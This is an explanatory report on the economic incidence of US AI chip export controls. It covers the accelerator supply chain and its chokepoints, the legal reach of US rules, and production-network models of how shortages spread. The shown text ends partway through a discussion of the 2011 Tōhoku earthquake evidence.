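# Predicting the Economic Side Effects of AI Chip Export Controls with Production Network Models

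## The chip supply chain, the controls on it and the question of who pays

AI chip export controls forbid companies to sell the most powerful AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries and buyers, or require a government licence for the sale. The United States introduced far-reaching controls in October 2022, mainly targeting China, and has revised them many times since. The purpose is to limit their access to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Frontier training, which produces the most capable models of the day, needs a very large amount of compute.

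Export controls also have costs. A chip designer loses customers, its suppliers lose orders, and manufacturers with no interest in AI may have to pay more for a part or be unable to get it. Economists use the word "incidence" to mean who ultimately bears a cost, rather than whom the law names.

Predicting who will bear the costs of export controls requires knowing who depends on whom. A production network shows which firms or industries supply inputs to which others. Upstream means towards suppliers, and downstream means towards customers and final buyers. Economists have used these networks to model how the effects of losing one supplier spread to other firms, and they have tested the models on events such as the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake in Japan. It is far from obvious that a model that accurately predicts the effects of an earthquake will also predict those of a US Commerce Department rule.

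### From design to data centre

An accelerator, such as one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, is a chip designed for AI calculations. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) points out that no country leads at every stage of making accelerators. Some stages are chokepoints, with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut off everyone downstream.

The supply chain starts with design, where four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, lead the field, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). They leave the manufacturing to others. Their engineers lay out circuits with specialised software, and the think tank MacroPolo counts the programs of two firms, Cadence and Synopsys, among the industry's chokepoints. Engineers also license ready-made circuit designs. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* cites industry data from around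 2021 showing that American firms held 96% of the market for design software and 52% of the market for ready-made designs, while the British firm Arm held another 43% of the latter. Lin doubts that such shares give lasting control, because software and designs are easier to pass on than machines. The US government nonetheless restricted software sales in May 2025, when it told the software firms that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

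Manufacturing equipment is harder to get round. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds circuits in layers on silicon discs called wafers. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to make the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, which cost around $150 million each. ASML shares the market for less advanced deep ultraviolet machines with Nikon of Japan. Fabs also need tools other than lithography machines. In Lin's figures, two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, made 91% of one important class of tool for depositing thin films, and two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals.

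Those shares have begun to change. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, which uses 2024 data, reports that Chinese toolmakers have gained ground since 2019 in polishing, etching and deposition, but that lithography is still a critical constraint. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (June 2026) describes a similar position for China's own accelerators and lists both memory production and lithography as hard bottlenecks.

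Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The manufacturer cuts each finished wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. A new fabrication plant takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, so a buyer who loses access to TSMC cannot expect a rival to open one within a few months.

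A logic die needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary memory dies stacked so that data can reach the processor very quickly. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The memory business had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and CNAS attributes the decline to repeated cycles of boom and bust. HBM is now the most expensive part of an accelerator, and Epoch AI puts it at about two-thirds of component costs by the end of 2025.

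TSMC packages the logic die and the memory stacks together by placing them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process with the trade name CoWoS. Conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections, so packaging is another chokepoint, also controlled by TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that a logic die leaves fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about 8 weeks before. A stoppage at the fab would reach the customer about four months later.

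AI uses very different shares of these inputs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four leading AI chip designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took most of the remaining dies. Restricting packaging would therefore affect few buyers outside AI, whereas restricting advanced fabrication would also affect the phone industry.

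Finished accelerators go into data centres. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure, according to CNAS. Some of these companies train their own models, and cloud providers also rent out processing time. Rentals are harder to police than the trade in hardware, because customs officers can stop shipments of chipmaking machines, memory stacks and finished accelerators, but only data crosses the border when a customer in Shanghai rents an accelerator in Malaysia.

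### What an export control is, and how it reaches a factory in Taiwan

American chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the legal framework. The Act lets the president regulate exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled items and decides which destinations need a licence for each. It also keeps the Entity List, a list of companies to which exporters may not sell listed goods without a licence. How strict a licence requirement is depends on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse applications by default, which lawyers describe as a near ban.

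These controls would have little effect if they applied only within the United States, since TSMC makes the logic dies in Taiwan and two of the three memory makers are Korean. US law also covers foreign-made items in two ways. An item falls under American rules if it contains more than a minimal share of US-origin parts or technology, and the foreign direct product rule can apply even to an item with no American parts.

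The foreign direct product rule applies only when a chip meets both a product test and a destination test. The version for advanced computing chips appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A listed chip made abroad meets the product test if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. The destination test depends on where the chip is going, and for advanced computing chips it now includes every destination in the world. If a Taiwanese fab makes a die with an American deposition tool, the second branch of the product test means that the tool can be enough to bring the die under US jurisdiction, whoever designed it. The Bureau's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* confirms that a related version, for sales involving certain named companies, covers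 even unfinished wafers.

US jurisdiction therefore passes down the supply chain from tool to chip to server, much as a shortage would. In 2020, BIS used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, covering chips that any firm made for it with US technology or equipment. It extended the rule to advanced computing in 2022 and to chipmaking equipment in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 extension, together with new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), brought in South Korean firms operating in China. For some chipmaking machines, the United States also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls with its own.

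The main steps since 2022 are these:

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and for the equipment to make them, and widens the foreign direct product rule to match.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightens the 2022 rule, and the controls now catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits.
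- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with three tiers of countries, and in May announces that it will not enforce it.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, adds licence requirements for five more countries and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

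The Diffusion Rule went unenforced between May 2025 and November 2026, but BIS's position, as reported by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), is that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China still needed a licence under a requirement from November 2023. A data centre with no Chinese owner, however, could buy accelerators and rent remote access to Chinese customers. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets that arrangement. It removes most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

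### Who pays, and what a forecast would need

The January 2026 change came with a 25% tariff on H200s bound for China, which applies when they enter the United States from Taiwan for testing before going on to China, according to the Congressional Research Service. The importer legally owes the tariff, but the cost could fall on Nvidia through a thinner margin or on the Chinese buyer through a higher price. We can't tell from the legal text which of them will bear it.

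It is harder still to work out who pays for an outright ban, because no money changes hands and the losses are goods that do not get made or sold. A supplier that seems sure to lose sales may also keep its output steady by serving other buyers. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty had stalled H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved its production slots at TSMC to its next generation of chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had confirmed orders. CNAS cites this as a direct trade-off between Chinese and American buyers. TSMC's fabs were presumably as busy as before, so a forecast that subtracted the stalled Chinese orders from Taiwanese output would have been badly wrong about who bore the loss.

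Theory alone cannot determine even the direction of the effect on companies in third countries. Bonnet and colleagues describe two opposing forces. The foreign direct product rule and pressure on allies reduce what Japanese or European firms can sell to China, but Chinese buyers who have lost their American suppliers turn to those same firms for replacements.

The case for using production network models here depends on four premises:

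1. Losses travel along supply links by rules that a model can state. If a fab loses one input, there must be some regular relation between that loss and the fall in its output, and between that fall and the trouble of its customers.
2. A control acts enough like a disaster for those rules to apply. An earthquake destroys capacity without warning, whereas a control leaves the factory standing and takes away a buyer, who may have stockpiled beforehand. Sellers adapt as well: after the 2022 rule Nvidia cut the speed of the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and went on selling to China, as the Congressional Research Service relates.
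3. Researchers can observe the relevant links. This is already difficult at the best-studied points of the chain. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and Epoch AI has to infer the number of chips sold from company revenues and estimated prices.
4. Forecasts hold outside the events to which economists fitted the models. A model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce one earthquake and still be of no use for the next shock.

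The premises can fail separately, with different effects. If only the third fails, a model may get the total loss about right but assign it to the wrong firms. If the second fails, the total is suspect, however good the data.

A government might accept large losses in frontier training but still want to spare hospitals, carmakers and phone buyers. Controls are hard to aim at frontier training alone, because frontier accelerators share fabs with phone processors and a chip that can train a model can also run one for ordinary customers. A government could try to control how chips are used rather than the hardware itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes a step in that direction in its November 2026 rule, which exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies run, even when a Chinese company is renting the chips.

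## How network models trace a shortage through an economy

Economists have two main rules for estimating how much an economy loses when the supply of an input falls. One multiplies the fraction of the input lost by what buyers were spending on it, and the other multiplies that fraction by the value of everything made with it. For integrated circuits, the two estimates differ by a factor of about ten. Both can be right because they apply to different periods after a shock, so a forecaster has to know which period matters and what each rule assumes.

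### The input–output table and the Leontief inverse

Both rules start from an input–output table, which lists how much each industry buys from every other industry. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's total sales gives a matrix Ω, whose entry Ωᵢⱼ is the fraction of industry i's revenue that it spends on input j.

Most of the arithmetic below uses an invented economy with a GDP of 1,000. Its carmakers sell cars worth 100 to final buyers and spend 2, or 2% of their revenue, on microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips that control things like windows and brakes. Its data-service companies sell services worth 60 and spend 20, a third of their revenue, on accelerators. No one else buys either chip.

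Direct shares leave out the suppliers' own suppliers. Suppose data-service companies spend a third of their revenue on accelerators and 5% directly on memory, while accelerator makers spend 30% of their revenue on memory. The indirect link adds a third of 30%, or 10%, so memory makers receive 15 cents of every dollar that data services earn. Money may also flow in loops. If memory makers spend 2% of their revenue on data services, 0.3 of those 15 cents goes back to the data-service companies, which pass 15% of it to memory makers again, and so on in ever smaller amounts.

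The Leontief inverse does this adding up for every pair of industries at once. It bears the name of Wassily Leontief, who pioneered input–output analysis in the 1930s:

Ψ = (I − Ω)⁻¹ = I + Ω + Ω² + Ω³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts each industry's own output. Ω contains direct purchases, Ω² contains purchases made through one intermediate supplier, and Ω³ contains those made through two. The sum converges because every industry spends part of its revenue on labour, so less money reaches suppliers in each round. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, interpret each entry of the sum as one producer's total reliance on another.

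The matrix records spending in a single period and treats each industry as one producer with one mix of inputs. A table with one row for all semiconductors cannot distinguish a microcontroller from an accelerator. The matrix also measures reliance in money, so the 2% entry for microcontrollers shows that they are cheap but not whether a car will start without them.

### Domar weights and Hulten's theorem

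An industry's Domar weight, λ, is its sales divided by GDP. In the invented economy, microcontrollers have a weight of 0.2% and accelerators have a weight of 2%. The Leontief inverse gives the same weights when one multiplies each final good's share of GDP by its reliance on the input and adds up the results. Cars make up 10% of GDP and carmakers spend 2% of their revenue on microcontrollers, which gives 0.2%. The weights of all industries add up to more than one because GDP counts only final goods, while total sales count a chip when the carmaker buys it and again as part of the car.

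Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that these weights are all one needs to know about a small shock:

d log Y = Σ λᵢ d log Aᵢ

Y is real GDP, Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and "d log" means a small proportional change. A 1% fall in the productivity of accelerator makers lowers GDP by 0.02%.

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) explains the intuition. If an industry needs 5% more resources to make a chip, the chip costs about 5% more, and the economy gives up an extra 5% of what it was already spending on that chip. Buyers will also change what they purchase, but if their original choices were the best available, small changes gain or lose almost nothing. In a made-up economy where the shocked producer's sales equal a fifth of GDP, the theorem predicts that a 10% fall in productivity costs 2% of GDP, while solving Elliott and Jackson's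 full model gives 2.2%.

Two economies with the same sales figures therefore suffer the same loss, even if their networks are completely different. Baqaee and Farhi call the theorem "something of a bugbear" for research on production networks because it seems to make the networks irrelevant.

However, the theorem holds only if the shock is small, prices have adjusted until every market clears, and total employment stays the same, so that anyone who loses a job in one industry finds one in another. Elliott and Jackson note that if a second producer makes the same good at the same price, the first producer's Domar weight is only an upper limit on the damage, because customers can switch.

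Hulten's theorem also requires the economy to be efficient to begin with, which rules out taxes, tariffs and prices well above cost. *Networks, Barriers, and Trade* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2024) drops this condition and allows for many countries. When an economy starts out inefficient, a shock can move resources towards or away from the firms that use them best, and this changes GDP even when the shock is small. This seems to matter a lot for chips, because so few firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and EUV machines that there is little reason to assume prices stay close to costs. The paper also separates a country's output from its welfare. Even in an efficient world economy, a shock shifts income between the workers and owners of one country and those of another. Domar weights alone are not enough to determine the direction of that shift, so a forecaster needs more than Hulten's theorem to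 work out who gains and who loses from a chip control.

Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) argue in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* that the network matters even though it drops out of the formula, because it determines the sales figures. Trouble in a single industry can move a whole economy if that industry supplies all the others, an arrangement they call a star network. Economists had traditionally assumed that good and bad luck in n separate industries would average out, with the remaining volatility shrinking with the square root of n. This averaging can also fail when companies are linked indirectly, such as through shared suppliers. In 2008, Alan Mulally, the head of Ford, asked the US Senate to rescue his rivals General Motors and Chrysler, arguing that the three companies shared so many suppliers that the collapse of either rival would disrupt Ford within days.

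Acemoglu and colleagues examined the American input–output table for 1997, which covers 474 industries, and found that the links between industries looked more like a star than an even web. The averaging argument predicts that splitting the economy into a hundred times as many industries would reduce volatility from industry-level shocks tenfold. With the indirect links that Acemoglu and colleagues measured, volatility would fall by about half at most.

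Their model uses Cobb–Douglas production functions, in which every producer spends a fixed share of its budget on each input, whatever the prices. This assumption simplifies the mathematics and makes Hulten's formula exact for shocks of any size, but it is implausible for chips. If microcontrollers became ten times as expensive, a carmaker in the model would spend the same amount on them, receive a tenth as many and keep building cars by using slightly more of its other inputs.

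### Why large shocks cost more than the theorem implies

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a buyer replaces one input with another when their relative price changes. In a Cobb–Douglas economy it equals one. When it is near zero, buyers can hardly replace the input, and a shortage raises the price by a larger percentage than the quantity falls. Total spending on the scarce input then rises, and so does its Domar weight.

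Baqaee and Farhi showed that this movement of the weight is exactly what Hulten's theorem misses. To a second approximation, output after a shock to producer i is

log Y ≈ log Ȳ + λᵢ log Aᵢ + ½ (dλᵢ / d log Aᵢ) (log Aᵢ)²

where Ȳ is output before the shock and productivity before the shock equals one. The term with λᵢ alone is Hulten's. The last term depends on how fast the Domar weight changes as productivity changes. The weight is the slope of output with respect to productivity, so if it rises while supply shrinks, each further percentage point of lost supply costs more than the one before. For inputs that are easy to replace the sign flips and the theorem overstates the damage.

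Hulten's rule can greatly understate the damage from a large shortage. Baqaee and Farhi derive an exact formula for the simple case of goods that consumers buy directly. For a good with 2% of GDP and an elasticity of 0.1, if workers cannot move between industries, losing 10% of the good's output lowers GDP by 0.35%, compared with 0.2% under Hulten's rule. Losing half of it lowers GDP by 24%, compared with 1% under the rule. If workers can move freely into the affected industry, halving its productivity lowers GDP by only 1.9%, because the extra labour offsets part of the loss.

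A low elasticity therefore makes a shock catastrophic only if it is difficult to make more of the missing good. Making more leading-edge chips will probably remain difficult for as long as it takes to build a new fabrication plant.

Baqaee and Farhi also tested which version is closer to the real economy. They built a model of 88 American industries and set the elasticities at 0.9 between consumer goods, 0.5 between labour and intermediate inputs, and 0.001 among the intermediate inputs. They then compared how much the Domar weights moved from year to year in the model and in the data. On their index, the actual weights moved by 0.13, while the model's weights moved by 0.115 when workers stayed in their own industries and by 0.069 when they could move freely. This favours the less flexible version over a year, though the test assumes that only productivity shocks move the weights, and changes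 in taste surely move them too.

The harm from a shortage also depends on where the input sits in the network. In the 88-industry model, a large negative shock to oil and gas does far more damage than one to retail trade, although the two have similar sales. Under Hulten's theorem, by contrast, equal shocks to Walmart and to electricity producers do equal harm, because each has sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. Nearly every producer uses energy, so consumers cannot escape a shortage by changing what they buy, and the only relief comes from producers using less. When only a few industries use an input, consumers can shift their spending to goods made without it. By this reasoning, ordinary chips resemble energy, since almost all consumer electronics contain them, while accelerators are closer to a niche input. The harm from an accelerator shortage depends a good deal on whether customers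 of data services can switch to something else.

During the oil shocks of the 1970s, crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, and Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13% below its trend. Multiplying 13% by oil's 1972 share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Multiplying it by the average of the two shares, which captures the second-order term, gives 0.61%. The second calculation is convincing as history, but it uses the 1979 share, which nobody knew in 1973. A forecaster would have had to predict that share from elasticities, which are much harder to measure than sales.

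Baqaee and Farhi point out that industries tend to complement each other, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. The extra damage from a large shock therefore appears when a whole industry fails. Losing a single firm usually does less damage than its sales suggest, because rivals step in. But losing a chokepoint firm such as TSMC is close to losing the whole industry, so the extra damage would appear there too.

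### Which way the losses travel

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a shock spreads from the industry where it starts only to that industry's customers, and then to their customers in turn. The affected industry produces less, which tends to reduce its orders from suppliers, but its price also rises, which increases what it is willing to pay for inputs. With fixed spending shares, these two effects cancel exactly, so the industry's revenue and its spending with each supplier stay the same.

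Baqaee and Farhi reach a related result without assuming fixed spending shares, for an economy with one kind of labour that can work in any industry. The price of a good then depends only on the costs of the firms upstream of it. Higher costs pass only from supplier to customer, so an industry's importance for total output depends on its customers, not its suppliers. Quantities and sales can still change upstream, but this does not alter suppliers' prices.

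The result that losses travel only downstream fails if some workers or machines can be used in only one industry. If a fab loses its customers and its equipment has no other use, the equipment earns less, so the loss travels upstream. Chip manufacturing uses a lot of such specialized equipment, so models with only downstream losses seem a poor choice for it.

Elliott and Jackson describe a more physical route, in which a producer that lacks one part stops buying the others, and workers at the companies that make those other parts stand idle. A shortage of HBM, for example, would reduce the number of accelerators Nvidia can finish, so it would need fewer logic dies even though the fab that makes them is working normally. In a world with a single final good, the wages lost along the whole chain equal the value of the final goods lost. A forecaster who adds the upstream losses to the lost final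 output therefore counts the same damage twice. The upstream losses determine who bears the damage, and Elliott and Jackson use them to measure how much harm one country can do to another.

The prediction that suppliers will sit idle assumes they can't find other customers. TSMC could presumably sell some of the unused capacity to phone makers. Even so, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) found losses among both the customers and the suppliers of Japanese firms in the area of the 2011 earthquake.

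### When there is no time to adjust

In a 2013 speech about what would happen if the power went off, former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers predicted that everyone except some economists would see that there is not much of an economy without electricity. Those economists would explain that electricity is only 4% of the economy, so losing 80% of it could not reduce output by more than about 3%.

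For Baqaee and Farhi, the mistake is using a linear approximation for effects that are nonlinear. Elliott and Jackson think there is a more basic problem, which is that the models described so far assume prices rise until supply matches demand. If a cheap chip that a car cannot run without becomes scarce, the chip's price in such a model rises sharply, but the car's price barely changes and production continues. During the pandemic, car production stopped instead, because contracts had fixed the prices and suppliers, and finding a new source for a part can take months or years.

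Elliott and Jackson therefore separate four periods according to what can change.

| Period | Prices and suppliers | Labour | Production methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Medium run | Flexible | Fixed | Fixed |
| Long run | Flexible | Flexible | Fixed |
| Very long run | Flexible | Flexible | Flexible |

Hulten's theorem covers the long run and, under some further conditions, the very long run, provided that the shock is small. The short run needs a different calculation. Each producer has a recipe that lists how much labour and how much of each input it needs for one unit of output. The calculation then goes as follows:

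1. Start with the quantities that every producer shipped to every customer before the shock.
2. Cut the output of the shocked producers by the percentage shortage, and cut each customer's deliveries by the same percentage.
3. For every customer, work out what fraction of its normal supply of each input still arrives. Its output falls to the lowest of these fractions.
4. Cut that customer's own deliveries in proportion, and repeat until nothing changes.

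If the network has loops, the cuts may go around them many times, but Elliott and Jackson prove that the process always converges. They also prove that it reaches the highest final output the surviving flows allow, as long as no buyer can switch suppliers or get priority over others. These rules are very rigid, but they do not assume that firms panic or hoard.

A ceiling on the loss follows from this. If s is the percentage shortage, then

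short-run loss ≤ s × value of all final goods that use the input, directly or indirectly

long-run loss ≈ s × sales of the input

Elliott and Jackson illustrate the gap between short-run and long-run losses with integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion. A 5% fall in productivity costs about $25 billion in the long run. In the short run, a 5% shortage stops production of 5% of the final goods that contain integrated circuits. Those goods are worth around $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion. These are round numbers for illustration, not a forecast. The ratio of short-run to long-run losses would be even larger for the most basic chips, which cost a few cents each and go into a huge range of products.

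Elliott and Jackson argue that lowering the elasticities in an ordinary model cannot reproduce their result. They imagine a pandemic that stops production of an input for three months, removing a quarter of the year's supply. A model that treats this as a 25% fall in productivity lets the industry hire more workers and make up much of the shortfall, which the pandemic would prevent. This is a good objection to models with mobile labour, but a weaker one to Baqaee and Farhi's version with immobile labour, where the industry cannot make up the lost output and a near-zero elasticity also produces huge damage. The two models still differ on who receives the remaining chips. In Baqaee and Farhi's, they go to the highest bidders, while in Elliott and Jackson's, every customer's supply falls by the same percentage.

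The long-run rule requires only the sales of the shocked industry, while the short-run rule requires data on every final good that contains the input, directly or indirectly. The two rules also rank industries differently. Inputs near the start of the chain tend to matter most in the short run because so many final goods depend on them, whereas inputs near the end matter more in the long run because their prices include the cost of everything before them.

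The short-run rule applies only to shortages. A producer that lacks nothing can't make more with an extra 10% of one input, because it would also need 10% more of all the others. In the long run, a small gain in an input raises output by about as much as an equal loss lowers it.

### When the loss reaches the ceiling

The short-run loss equals the ceiling if the shortage affects every producer of the input and all producers of any given good use the same set of inputs, because each step of the chain then passes on the full percentage cut. The loss also equals the ceiling if the network has no loops and every route from raw materials to the affected final goods passes through a shocked producer.

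The loss is usually smaller when buyers have several sources. A server maker that buys half its memory from each of two suppliers loses only 5% of its output when one of them cuts deliveries by 10%. The loss is also smaller when some firms make the same product with a design that doesn't need the missing part. Elliott and Jackson analyze a network in which every final good lies downstream of one producer, but some firms along the way also buy elsewhere. A 10% cut by that producer lowers GDP by 5.75% instead of the maximum 10%. Loops in the network can cancel this protection. If the server maker's other supplier itself depends on goods that the shortage holds back, its deliveries fall too, and the cuts reinforce each other until the loss approaches the maximum.

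According to Elliott and Jackson, cheap transport pushes an economy towards the ceiling because production of each good concentrates where it costs least. Fewer places can then fail, but any failure affects the whole industry. The chip supply chain is highly concentrated in this way. A fire at one of the three HBM makers would leave two in operation, but a rule that prevented all three from supplying a group of buyers would satisfy the industry-wide condition for those buyers.

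In the medium run, prices can move but workers and production methods cannot. Losses are smaller than in the short run because scarce inputs go to their most valuable uses. Elliott and Jackson expect that in a general chip shortage, carmakers would eventually outbid the makers of cheap toys, so most of the lost output would be toys. How quickly this happens is an open empirical question. They compare the short run to California's rolling blackouts of 2020, which cut off nearly all customers regardless of how much each needed the power. Contracts that give some users priority appeared only afterwards, in anticipation of the next shortage.

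Flexible prices can greatly reduce the loss from a shortage, or not reduce it at all. They don't reduce it if the shortage is industry-wide, every producer of a good uses the same inputs, and the scarce input goes into only one final good, because then there is no lower-value use to cut back.

### Microcontrollers against accelerators

The invented economy shows how much the choice of period can matter. Suppose a shock removes 10% of the supply of one of the two chips or, in the long run, raises its production cost by a corresponding amount.

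| | Microcontrollers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the chip | 2 | 20 |
| Final goods that use it | Cars worth 100 | Data services worth 60 |
| Domar weight | 0.2% | 2% |
| Long-run cost of a 10% shock | 0.2 | 2 |
| Short-run cost of a 10% shock | Up to 10 | Up to 6 |

In the long run, the accelerator shock reduces GDP ten times as much as the microcontroller shock, but in the short run the microcontroller shock can reduce GDP by 1%, compared with 0.6% for accelerators. The short-run loss is up to 50 times the long-run loss for microcontrollers and at most 3 times for accelerators. This multiplier is the value of the final goods divided by the sales of the chip, so it is larger for cheaper parts. Ranking the two industries by sales would therefore prioritize the wrong one for protection against a sudden shortage.

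The short-run figures count the full value of the missing cars, including the steel, the glass and the assembly workers' wages. That is correct only while the steelworkers and assembly workers have no other work. If they find other work, the loss falls towards the long-run figure.

These amounts are all annual rates, so the total cost depends on how long each period lasts. Suppose the short run lasts three months and the long-run cost continues indefinitely after that. The microcontroller shortage costs up to 2.5 in those three months and 0.2 a year afterwards, so the lasting cost would take more than twelve years to match the initial one. The accelerator shortage costs up to 1.5 at first and then 2 a year, so the lasting cost matches the initial one in nine months. A forecast that used only Hulten's theorem would therefore miss the early losses from the accelerator shortage but capture most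 of its eventual cost, while the cost of the microcontroller shortage depends almost entirely on the first few months.

Flexible prices can reverse the ranking again. Suppose half of the microcontrollers go into expensive cars worth 90 in total and half into cheap cars worth 10. If all carmakers face equal cuts, a 10% shortage costs 10. If the makers of expensive cars can outbid the others, the makers of cheap cars bear the whole shortage. They lose a fifth of their chips and a fifth of their output, which is worth only 2. If all data services are equally valuable, the accelerator shortage still costs 6, more than the microcontroller shortage. A forecaster therefore needs to know how sellers divide a scarce chip among their customers, which an input–output table does not show.

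Inventories delay all of these effects. Elliott and Jackson leave them out of their basic calculation, although they acknowledge that inventories can absorb part of a shock and that competition tends to keep them small. The deeper the cut in supply, the sooner inventories run out. A carmaker with one month's supply of microcontrollers could cover a 10% shortfall for ten months, but a complete stoppage for only one.

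## What the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake showed about supply links

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan caused a tsunami that flooded 561 square kilometres and disabled the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. Nearly 20,000 people died. The disaster also gave economists a rare chance to test whether losses spread along supply links, as network models assume.

It is usually hard to check whether one firm's trouble spreads to its suppliers and customers, because linked firms often do badly at the same time for a shared reason, such as a recession. An earthquake damages firms because of where they are, which has little to do with how well they were doing beforehand. Carvalho and colleagues therefore treated the disaster as a natural experiment, an event that divides firms into affected and unaffected groups almost at random. Most of the damage was in four prefectures,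 Aomori, Iwate, Miyagi and Fukushima, which produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Their combined growth rate fell by 2.2 percentage points, from 0.7% to −1.5%, in the fiscal year after the earthquake. Multiplying that drop by the prefectures' share of output gives a loss of about 0.1 points for the whole country, but Japan's growth fell by about 0.4 points.

The gap alone does not prove that supply links were responsible. Japan's annual growth had a standard deviation of 2.4 points over the previous decade, so a change of 0.4 points is well within the usual range. Comparisons between individual firms give much better evidence.

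### Following the losses from firm to firm

Carvalho and colleagues used the files of Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit-reporting agency. Japanese firms give the agency their sales figures and the names of their suppliers and customers when they want a credit report on a trading partner or hope to qualify as a supplier. The files cover about half of all firms in Japan, including nearly all of those with more than five employees. Each firm can name at most 24 suppliers and 24 customers, but the researchers could recover many of the largest firms' missing links from the thousands of smaller firms that named them. The files record which firms trade with each other but not how much they trade, and they give the address of each firm's headquarters but not of its plants.

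The researchers then counted how many links separated each firm from the nearest of the 20,861 firms in the disaster area. Firms at least five links away served as the control group. They excluded every firm with headquarters in the four prefectures, because damaged roads and railways could have hurt those firms regardless of their suppliers. They also compared firms only with others in the same industry and prefecture. The table shows how many percentage points sales growth fell, relative to the control group, in the year after the earthquake.

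| Links from the disaster area | Downstream (customers) | Upstream (suppliers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The losses spread to both suppliers and customers, which is evidence against models in which a shock reaches only customers. They faded slowly as they spread, especially downstream. The effect on any one firm was small, perhaps a tenth of the typical year-to-year variation in a firm's sales growth, but a great many firms were within four links of the disaster area.

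Oddly, firms inside the disaster area grew 3.3 percentage points more slowly than firms elsewhere, a smaller gap than the 3.8 points for their direct customers. This is partly because the two figures use different comparison groups. The firms elsewhere included the customers and suppliers that had also slowed down. The sample also includes only firms with sales figures for all three years, so it presumably misses many of the firms that closed.

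The fall also appeared among firms in western Japan, where it was 4.3 points for direct customers and 3.0 for direct suppliers. Power cuts could otherwise explain the fall, because they lasted into the summer and firms near the disaster area were more likely to trade with it. But the cuts stayed in the east, because the eastern and western grids run at different frequencies and little power can cross between them. Carvalho and colleagues also built a random network in which each firm kept its real number of customers, and found that distance in that network had almost no effect. This makes it unlikely that the fall was just a bad year for well-connected firms.

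The results are weaker for single-plant firms, where the fall was 2.3 points for both customers and suppliers. Some of the larger firms in the main sample may have owned plants in the disaster area, which would make the losses from supply links look bigger than they were. The single-plant firms with links to the area had also been growing slightly faster than the control group before the earthquake, so part of their slowdown could be a return to normal.

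An early version of the study, *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and Saito, 2014), reported a fall for customers of firms in the affected areas, but it was statistically significant only for customers of firms that had gone out of business. The later version, which has a different design and many more checks, gives more convincing evidence of a downstream effect, but the early results show that the size of the effect depends on which firms one counts as hit by the disaster.

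### From firms' sales to national output

Comparing firms with a control group cannot measure the total loss, because the control group may have suffered too. Carvalho and colleagues therefore built a network model in which the disaster destroys part of the capital (buildings and machines) of each firm it hits. They had no damage figures for individual firms, so they assumed that each of these firms lost 32.5% of its capital, the midpoint of a range derived from government estimates. They then looked for the elasticities of substitution that best explained the changes in firms' sales.

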